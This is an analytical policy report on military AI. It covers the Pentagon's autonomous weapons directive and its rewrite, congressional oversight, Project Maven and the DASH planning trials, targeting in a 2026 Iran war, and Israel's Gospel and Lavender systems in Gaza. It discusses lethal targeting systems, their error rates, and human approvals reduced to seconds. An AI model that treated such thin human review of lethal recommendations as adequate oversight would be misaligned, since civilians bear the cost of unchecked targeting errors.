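In 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that it had not yet had to put any weapon through the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or every such weapon had received a waiver.

That seems to be the last clear answer the Pentagon has given in public. When campaigners asked about the review's history in early 2023, officials said they could not comment on specific weapons, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same reply that September. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

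The change from "none" to a refusal to comment might mean that weapons have since gone through the review, but it might equally mean that the press office has become more cautious. The public record up to 2019 contains no case of the review stopping a dangerous weapon or delaying a useful one, which weakens the arguments of both its defenders and its critics.

### The order to rewrite the directive

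On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Much of it concerns suppliers and grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. One paragraph gives the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that.

The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive should change. It criticizes the "undue bureaucracy" of earlier administrations and calls for an end to unnecessary barriers to deployment. But it also requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A drone that hunts for targets on its own after losing its communications link would be hard to reconcile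 with a literal reading of that definition, so an update that follows the memorandum closely could be stricter than the 2023 text on this point.

Two people who know the policy well were fairly calm about the order. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Horowitz said of the memorandum that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" and that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought 90 days would be enough time for modest revisions but too little to do a sweeping overhaul properly.

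The deadline was September 3, but as of December 5 no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it. The 2023 version is still the only public guide to the process, and it is unknown what, if anything, the rewrite changes.

The Pentagon is building a new drone command that will use these weapons. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for it to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

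### What Congress requires, and what it may add

Congress has not yet written the directive's approval process into law, but it has used the annual defense bill to demand information. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

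*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the newest requirement, is part of Congress's National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. It requires the defense secretary to notify congressional committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

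The notice comes after the decision, so a weapon could be in combat for a month before any member of Congress hears of the waiver. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that the secretary also does not have to report when a waiver lasts longer than estimated, so a six-month waiver could continue for years with only one notice to Congress.

The bill for fiscal 2027 may go much further. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 5. It would give the Pentagon a year to update the directive, with procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force. The Senate committee finished a more detailed version on June 10, as Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes. It would:

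- write the existing senior review into law
- require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control
- require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses

The Senate text also calls for "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Another section, from Kelly and the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills of its troops. Only this provision deals with dependence on AI.

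Although detailed, the Senate version would not put a human in the loop either. Liang notes that it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also does not mention the waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one.

The bill was still open on October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits. The final wording may differ substantially from both committee versions. The database of near misses may be the most useful proposal, because serious errors are too rare for any one unit to learn much from its own.

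### Fewer people to run the tests

The approval process is only as good as the tests it relies on. The armed services test their own weapons, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, approves the test plans for major programs and judges the results. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone outside the service that wants a weapon would decide whether it works.

That check is getting weaker. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Congress can refuse the cut. If it doesn't, DOT&E could end up with more work and far less money, because the Senate committee's bill would also have it make sure that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The judgment would then rest more heavily on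 the services that asked for the weapons.

Testing an autonomous weapon takes an unusual amount of work because the errors that matter are rare. Suppose the Army's drone wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 harmless vehicles it meets. It would still have about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of making no mistakes in a trial with 100 such vehicles.

To be 95% confident that a weapon's error rate is no higher than *p*, testers need roughly 3/*p* encounters without an error. The table assumes 20 encounters per day of testing.

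| Error rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 |

Even these figures are optimistic, since they hold only if the test range resembles the war. If the enemy starts hiding tanks under farm tarpaulins, or engineers retrain the software, some of the earlier results no longer apply. Simulation, which the directive encourages, can produce thousands of encounters overnight, but the simulated enemy uses only the tactics its programmers thought of.

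### Should approval be faster?

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also kills, because soldiers without a defense against drones remain in danger while a working one awaits approval. Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memo of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "speed wins" and that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfect AI. Technology also ages quickly, and Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a new policy on AI can be out of date within six months.

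These are good arguments for buying weapons faster but weaker ones against Directive 3000.09, since no weapon had gone through its senior review by 2019. The directive may have discouraged people from proposing weapons, because the 2012 text did not explain whom to ask or how. The 2023 text largely fixed that. Much of the delay probably has other causes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 to reform the lengthy process for approving weapons that shoot down drones. Yet many of these weapons could already skip the senior review if an operator supervised them and they defended a base or a vehicle.

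The arguments against haste come partly from people who want the weapons to succeed. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he was "all for speed", but that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, objects to autonomy in one setting in particular. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he recalls a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorized fire, and it wounded two of his own men.

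Ramos concludes that machines might choose targets at high altitude or on the open ocean, but never in close combat on the ground. His story doesn't quite support this, because the judgment that failed was human, and he accepts that software might have flagged the contradictions he missed. The story does show that several sources can agree and all be wrong, and a machine combining the same sources could make the same mistake.

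Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, raised a different danger a week after Trump signed the memorandum. American forces depend on other countries for bases and for permission to fly overhead. If an autonomous weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, that ally might withdraw its permission. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident deliberately, by feeding false signals to a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked:

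1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and from software that recommends targets?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use such incidents to undermine American access to allied bases and airspace?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths?
4. What protects civilians in the countries that host American forces?
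5. Have allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and how often?
6. Which staff are responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have any of its own?

Gallego asked for answers by June 26. When NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter, he had heard nothing. His scenario is hypothetical, and no known incident matches it. But it gives a military reason for caution, since losing an air base could hurt the United States more than fielding a drone a few months early would help it.

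Horowitz is less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have good reason to, since an unreliable weapon can hit their own side. But they had the same reason before 2003, when repeated exercises showed that Patriot's encrypted identification system performed badly, and the Army still took it to war without repairing it.

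## Project Maven: software to fill a shortage of analysts

Directive 3000.09 seems to leave out software that only recommends targets. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that shows commanders what their sensors have found, suggests how to attack it, and passes on the order once a person gives it. More than 100,000 military personnel use it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video.

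### More video than people could watch

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than the military had trained analysts to watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that some drones filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage. The size of the backlog isn't public, but for comparison CSIS cites an executive at the commercial satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, keeping up with those images would take more than 20,000 analysts.

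The analysts who did watch also missed things. In a demonstration, Cameron Stanley, a former head of Project Maven who is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described people staring at screens for 16 hours a day. "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things," he said (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

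Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using AI to go through the video first. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, which impressed Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary. Work approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year. The team met that deadline, according to Lawfare's review of a book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

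Project Maven was an almost purely gap-filling investment. The footage already existed, and without an algorithm, even an imperfect one, much of it would have gone unwatched.

### From labels on video to strike orders

Labeling objects solved only part of the problem, because analysts also had to gather information from systems that didn't work together. Cukor told an interviewer in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analyzing it. Palantir's software put data from the different sources on one map. By 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

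The developers then added tools for later steps of the targeting cycle, such as ranking the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike. Most recently, they added large language models, which let staff question the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of the program, said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that a language model raised it to 5,000. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) repeats these numbers, which come without error rates.

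In the public demonstrations and descriptions of Maven, a person still acts at every step:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone images | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Fix and track | Combines the detection with other data and follows the object on a map | An operator decides whether to send it forward as a potential target |
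| Target | Proposes plans and ranks weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | Staff check that the target is lawful and set its priority; a commander chooses a plan |
| Engage | Sends the order to the unit or weapon | Somebody with the authority orders the strike |
| Assess | Shows video of the result and stores damage reports | Analysts judge what the strike did |

So Maven, used this way, has a human in the loop, but several of these human actions are clicks. Stanley described creating a detection as "left click, right click, left click", after which the detection moves into a workflow. The table doesn't show whether the analyst studied the image for ten minutes or two seconds. Israel's war in Gaza provides more evidence on how carefully people check such recommendations.

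The arrangement could also change without new software. In *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that proposing targets for people to review is fundamentally different from "doing targeting off of it". The official thought Maven could in theory move from the first use to the second as the Pentagon makes it a permanent program.

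### What it took besides the models

People labeled at least 4 million images of warships and other military objects to train the algorithms, according to *Project Maven*, an online encyclopedia entry. Developers later had to adjust the algorithms because changes in the weather made them less accurate. The rest of the military's data is often in worse condition. Steckler quotes the manager of an Army AI project who said in 2024 that its data was scattered, unlabeled and in "pretty tough shape".

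Young software companies also needed somewhere secure to work, so ECS Federal, the contractor that coordinated the project, adapted a network it had built for sharing information in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the research center CSET, found that ECS brought in at least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70. The contracts set goals rather than detailed specifications, and each round of development, testing and feedback lasted 90 days. Another contractor tested the software continuously. When the Pentagon bought Patriot's software, by contrast, users tried it only near the end of the process.

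Some companies worked before they had a contract, or at a loss, so the published sums understate what the early system cost. The government's own spending has since grown quickly:

| Period | Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ceiling of a five-year contract with Palantir | $480 million |
| May 2025 | New ceiling, through 2029 | Nearly $1.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 | Planned spending on the budget line that covers Maven | Over $103 million |
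| Fiscal 2026 | The same line | Over $240 million |
| Fiscal 2027 | Request for the same line | Over $2 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 to 2031 | Planned requests for the same line | Over $1.9 billion a year |

The budget figures, from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), cover software licenses, engineering, cloud computing and some related projects, but more than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request is for wider access to Maven. If Congress approves the requests, funding will total at least $9.6 billion over five years.

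The jump follows a memo of March 9, 2026, in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a *program of record* by the end of September. That status gives a program its own budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the status was mainly useful for signaling to the armed services that they should take over training and maintenance. Without it, she said, Maven had no formal training and too little computing power. She also thinks Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, and she worried that the new status might spoil what had worked.

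Computing remains a constraint. A DefenseScoop headline describes a "bottleneck" that could hold back the spread of AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the 2027 budget request includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure over several years, while Steckler gives $4.2 billion for what the Pentagon calls "sovereign AI infrastructure". The two figures probably cover different parts of the request, and either amount would support far more than Maven.

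Training has lagged furthest behind. Learning when to distrust a label takes much longer than creating an account, which takes minutes. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025, and the number grew at least fivefold in 16 months. The U.S. Army held a week of classes for future instructors in late February 2026, nearly nine years after the project began and in the same month that the war with Iran started. "Maven's use is being fielded so fast," said Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan at the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Corps has since moved to give more of its people accounts under a wider license that took effect on October 1.

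### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measurement of Maven's effect comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers practiced finding possible targets, filtering out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. The exercises started with simple simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

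A hundredfold saving in labor would be extraordinary, but the comparison can't really support it. It compares an exercise, where targets don't shoot back, with a war 20 years earlier, when computers, networks and satellites were all worse. Probasco's team interviewed participants and observed one development exercise, but nobody ran the same exercise with and without the AI. Still, if the true saving were only tenfold, the corps would need 20 people for work that once took 200.

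Accuracy also has to be judged separately from speed. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's human analysts. Those tests are several years old, and the software has improved since. A tool with 60% accuracy is valuable for footage that nobody would otherwise watch, but harmful if it replaces a more accurate analyst.

When the soldiers noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate, they switched it off. To notice this, they had to be able to recognize a tank in an image themselves, a skill that a cell may lose if its members only review the software's labels.

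Army leaders hoped that Maven would eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. By then the aim had moved well beyond clearing a backlog of video. An army that can choose targets at that rate has a lead over any rival that can't, so the investment had become partly gap-creating.

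### The DASH trials: plans by people and by machines

The Air Force has tested software for a later step, planning the attack itself, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The experiments tested tools other than Maven, built by companies and an Air Force software team, that propose *courses of action*, meaning which forces should do what and in which order.

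In the 2025 DASH-2 experiment, AI tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams working without AI. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that the machines had been about 400 times faster, but people would have to keep checking whether the plans were viable.

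That check could easily use up the time saved. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and an officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to check them. In one case, only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of the 300 plans would be invalid, so three good plans would be more useful to the officer than the full set.

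DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, brought together six industry teams and one Air Force team, with partners from Canada and Britain (ClearanceJobs, 2026). Their courses of action had to account for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. People typically took around 19 minutes to produce them, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

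The gap between 97% and 48% is partly due to the experiment's design, which compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. The scenario also involved several armed services and was of a kind that Air Force training doesn't usually cover, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). People might do much better at a familiar task. Even so, the result makes human review less reassuring. Spotting a flaw in a plan is usually easier than writing a good plan, but officers who get half of their own plans wrong may not notice the errors in 3% of the machine's.

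### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). Steckler puts the total at more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

CSIS writes that the military used Maven to help strike the first 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before. But the rate of strikes is a poor guide to how fast the military chose the targets. Planners usually prepare the opening strikes of an air campaign in advance, so many of the first day's targets had probably been on file for weeks or years. The later rate may be a better measure of Maven's contribution, because by then the military would have used up much of its prepared list.

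The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed, Al-Monitor reported in April. In June, court filings showed that the military had used a government version of Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, inside Maven during operations against Iran. Stanley said that the system had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. News organizations had earlier reported that Maven used Anthropic's Claude in the war, even as the Pentagon was moving to remove that company's models.

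It is therefore well established that AI took part in the targeting, but much less clear how much it decided. "Supported" could mean that software found a target nobody knew about, or that it helped an officer fill in a form. The former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was "running this war". The most useful number the Pentagon could publish is the share of Maven's recommendations that its staff rejected. A share near zero would suggest either that the software was very accurate or that staff did very little checking.

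The worst known case of civilian harm came on the first day, when a strike hit a school in the town of Minab. Iran said the strike killed 168 children aged seven to 12. Steckler puts the death toll at more than 175 children and teachers and notes that the strike is under formal investigation. According to media reports, the building was once part of a military complex.

No public evidence shows whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or whether a person or a program failed to notice that the building's use had changed. If an outdated record caused the error, human planners could have made it without AI. Software that draws on 179 sources might have caught it, but might also have repeated the old label and made it look better supported than it was. In either case, the safeguard would have been a person with a recent image of the building and enough time to look at it.

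### Faster strikes and slow adoption

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote his study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. He concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes on Iran but did not bring strategic success. He compares the count of targets to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were also a poor measure of who was winning.

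The Carnegie finding undermines the argument that a state should accept weaker checks because speed wins wars, since the United States already had the speed in Iran. It doesn't prove that Maven failed. The software was supposed to produce targets faster, and it seems to have done so. A bombing campaign can hit everything it aims at and still not make a government give in, and nobody can know how the war would have gone at a tenth of the pace.

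Steckler also asks why AI has not changed the US military more. Using drones as his main example, he sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, fitting new tools into units, and human oversight. Some of his evidence comes from his own career. The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an aging drone called the Shadow, which couldn't keep up with them. Units began leaving the drones at home when they deployed, but commanders had little reason to report failure. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to pairing the two aircraft.

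In another case, a defense official told Steckler that a warship captain fighting Houthi militants from Yemen in 2024 had put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler treats this as a sign of missing doctrine and training. The delay may also have been good judgment, given what happened to the Patriot crews who trusted a system they did not fully understand.

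Maven is a partial exception, having gained some 80,000 users in 16 months. Steckler accepts that pure software is simpler to build and spread than drones. Maven also required little organizational change, which probably helped. Staff still found, approved and struck targets in the usual order, only faster, and the services didn't have to disband units or retire aircraft. Steckler would keep two of his eight obstacles, testing and oversight, but modernize them. He argues that troops will use AI only as far as they trust it, so cutting the tests could slow adoption.

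### No fixed check for human oversight

A weapon that picks its own targets has to pass the senior review, at least on paper. For software that recommends targets, the closest equivalent is the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's process for buying software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the pathway's rules would lead a program office to build in human control.

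They invented a program, partly modeled on Project Maven, that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. They then worked through the documents that officials must produce before development starts and graded the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. For comparison, they did the same with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

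Only testing received a rating of "explicit", and only because the Pentagon's AI office had published extra guidance. The other four subjects (data, cybersecurity, maintenance and human oversight) were rated "partial". The Pentagon has many principles about human responsibility for AI, but the pathway has no fixed mechanism to verify, before development begins, that the design lets people supervise and override the system, though a program office can plan for this if it thinks of it. The ordinary rules were good enough for the flight planner, because a person can check a route against known fuel and weather figures.

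The study can't show that any real system lacks an override, because its program is imaginary, one person did all the grading, and the analysis stops before development. Another limit is that Maven reached most of its users through licenses for a commercial product, which Lugo and Davis distinguish from programs in which the military builds and maintains its own AI. Their finding still exposes a gap between two sets of rules. The weapons directive seems not to cover targeting software, and the software rules don't require anyone to confirm that a human can control it.

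In his memo, Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for Maven, but the Pentagon's operational test office will have fewer people to help apply them. Steckler puts the cut to its staff at nearly 74%. The figure usually given is one-half, and Steckler's is probably higher because it includes contractors.

### Dependence at home and among allies

Stanley said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This is convenient for staff who used to copy information from one screen to another, but a headquarters that has retired its older systems can't simply go back to them if Maven fails.

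The Pentagon has recognized part of this problem. Maven runs in the cloud, and the 2027 budget request includes $60 million for a browser-based command center for troops with poor connections. Dependence on the supplier may last longer. The former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became the military's central platform for command, it "would lock them in for a decade."

Allies have mostly bought such systems rather than built them. NATO acquired its own version for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its operations, and planned to start using it within 30 days, according to another copy of the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*. Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

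The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* points out that building advanced models takes skilled people, computing power and good data, and that export controls on hardware make it harder still. A smaller state that licenses a finished product avoids most of that work and expense. Allies who use the same software can also share a picture of the battlefield more easily, because Maven can limit what each user sees according to role and security clearance. NATO members tried this in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023.

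In return, the buyer comes to depend on decisions it does not control. The Belfer Center warns that national security increasingly depends on the business choices and ethical standards of a few technology companies. A foreign buyer of Maven may also depend on Washington, whose quarrel with Anthropic affected which language models Palantir could offer in the American version. A ministry in Warsaw has far less influence over Palantir than the Pentagon does, but it can limit the risk by keeping its own copies of its data, negotiating what happens if the service stops, and having its staff regularly run a targeting cycle without the software.

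## Israel's target lists in Gaza: when human approval becomes a formality

On October 7, 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with an air campaign so intense that it soon ran short of targets. Before the war, analysts had built a *target bank*, a database of militants and sites that they had researched and vetted one by one. The air force used up much of it within days, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

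The army partly caused the shortage of targets itself. On the day of the attack, its leaders authorized strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters, whom it had mostly not targeted in earlier campaigns. Israel estimated that Hamas had roughly 30,000 members in Gaza, and it had not routinely tracked the junior ones. Political pressure added to the demand for targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an Israeli newspaper account in which the chief of staff told the cabinet after two days that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets.

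AI software made up the difference. In that sense it was a gap-filling investment, but the size of the gap depended on whom the army had decided to attack.

### How the Gospel and Lavender work

The *Gospel* (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other sites to bomb. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024 describes it as hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vets each suggestion, and if it passes, a senior officer adds it to the target bank. According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a day.

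*Lavender* marks people. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, revealed the system on the evidence of six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, it worked like this in the first weeks of the war:

1. Engineers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
2. The software learned which features these people shared. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples for a system of this kind, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
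3. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
4. Officers chose a threshold, and everyone above it became a potential target.
5. An officer checked the name.
6. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when the person entered the family home.
7. Officers estimated how many civilians the strike would kill, compared the number with a fixed limit, and approved or rejected the strike.

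Both systems are decision-support systems, and both formally keep a human in the loop. The dispute is over what happened at the fifth step.

### What the army denies and what later reporting found

| Question | First reports, April 2024 | The military's reply | Reporting in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that scores people and produces kill lists | A database for cross-referencing intelligence | One investigation describes a scoring program, another a database of phone numbers and addresses |
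| Who confirms a name? | For junior militants, an officer checked only that the person was male | An analyst must examine every target independently | It varied by unit: some relied on Lavender alone, others wanted much more |
| How long did it take? | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | No figure | Three minutes to five hours for suggestions from both systems |
| How many civilians could a strike endanger? | A fixed limit of 15 or 20 for a junior militant | Officers assess each strike individually | An order allowed up to 20 |

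The IDF told The Guardian that it doesn't use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, months before the war, the head of Unit 8200's AI center described a system that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to Abraham. Three people familiar with Lavender also described its scores to The Washington Post. The army may mean that a score isn't a final identification, which would be a narrower claim.

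The first reports, though, made the checks sound more uniform than they were. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people told the Post that the army cut this to one when the war began, and a soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes skipped the check. Kingsley reports that some officers confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

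The officers' accounts of the timing are also hard to reconcile. Several said that about two weeks into the war, the army gave permission to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. Another, in a later part of Abraham's article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, said that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped to save bombs. Perhaps units differed in this too, but nobody outside the army can say how many strikes went ahead on the weakest check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders can't settle the wider dispute without full access to the systems.

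### Twenty seconds for each name

At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, to check them all. The army's own check had found that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong, which would mean about 3,700 wrong entries.

Analysts got the 10% figure by checking a random sample of several hundred names by hand. If the sample was 300, chance alone would leave the true error rate between about 7% and 13%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The figure also describes the list at only one threshold, and a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the threshold changed and that the army attacked at a lower one "in a day without targets".

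The size of the list at its longest is another reason to think that its error rate was higher then. If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300 militants. Israel thought that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's fighters would add to that total, but Lavender would still have had to find nearly every militant in the territory. It seems more likely that the list was based on a broad definition of a militant or that more than 10% of the names were wrong. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

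The sample may also have missed errors that arose later in the process. B. said that most of the mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. The name on the list can then be correct while the bomb hits somebody else's house. The check B. described was to listen for a male voice, so it would have passed the son, the brother and most of the strangers.

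None of this gives a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and no public record shows how many of the people it killed were listed by mistake.

The calculation does help show whether the army had enough staff for a better check. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target center around the clock. The table shows the work divided among them.

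| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Share of each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | About 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | About 15 eight-hour shifts |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | About 77 eight-hour shifts |

A one-hour check of every name would have taken this staff about two weeks, and longer in practice because they had other work, including the Gospel's suggestions. But a staff shortage can't fully explain the short check. An intelligence source who defended it told Abraham that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower, and that the army was willing to accept the software's margin of error.

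### Decisions that mattered more than the approvals

An officer who approves a strike decides about one house, while whoever sets the threshold decides about thousands of people at once, without anyone having to look at any of them. The army has published no error rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a strict threshold gives 20,000 names, of which 5% are wrong, and lowering it adds 17,000 people who look less like known militants, of whom 25% are wrongly listed. The error rate for the whole list rises to only 14%, but the lower threshold added four out of five of the wrong names. B. said that when the definition widened, the software began to suggest police officers and civil defense workers.

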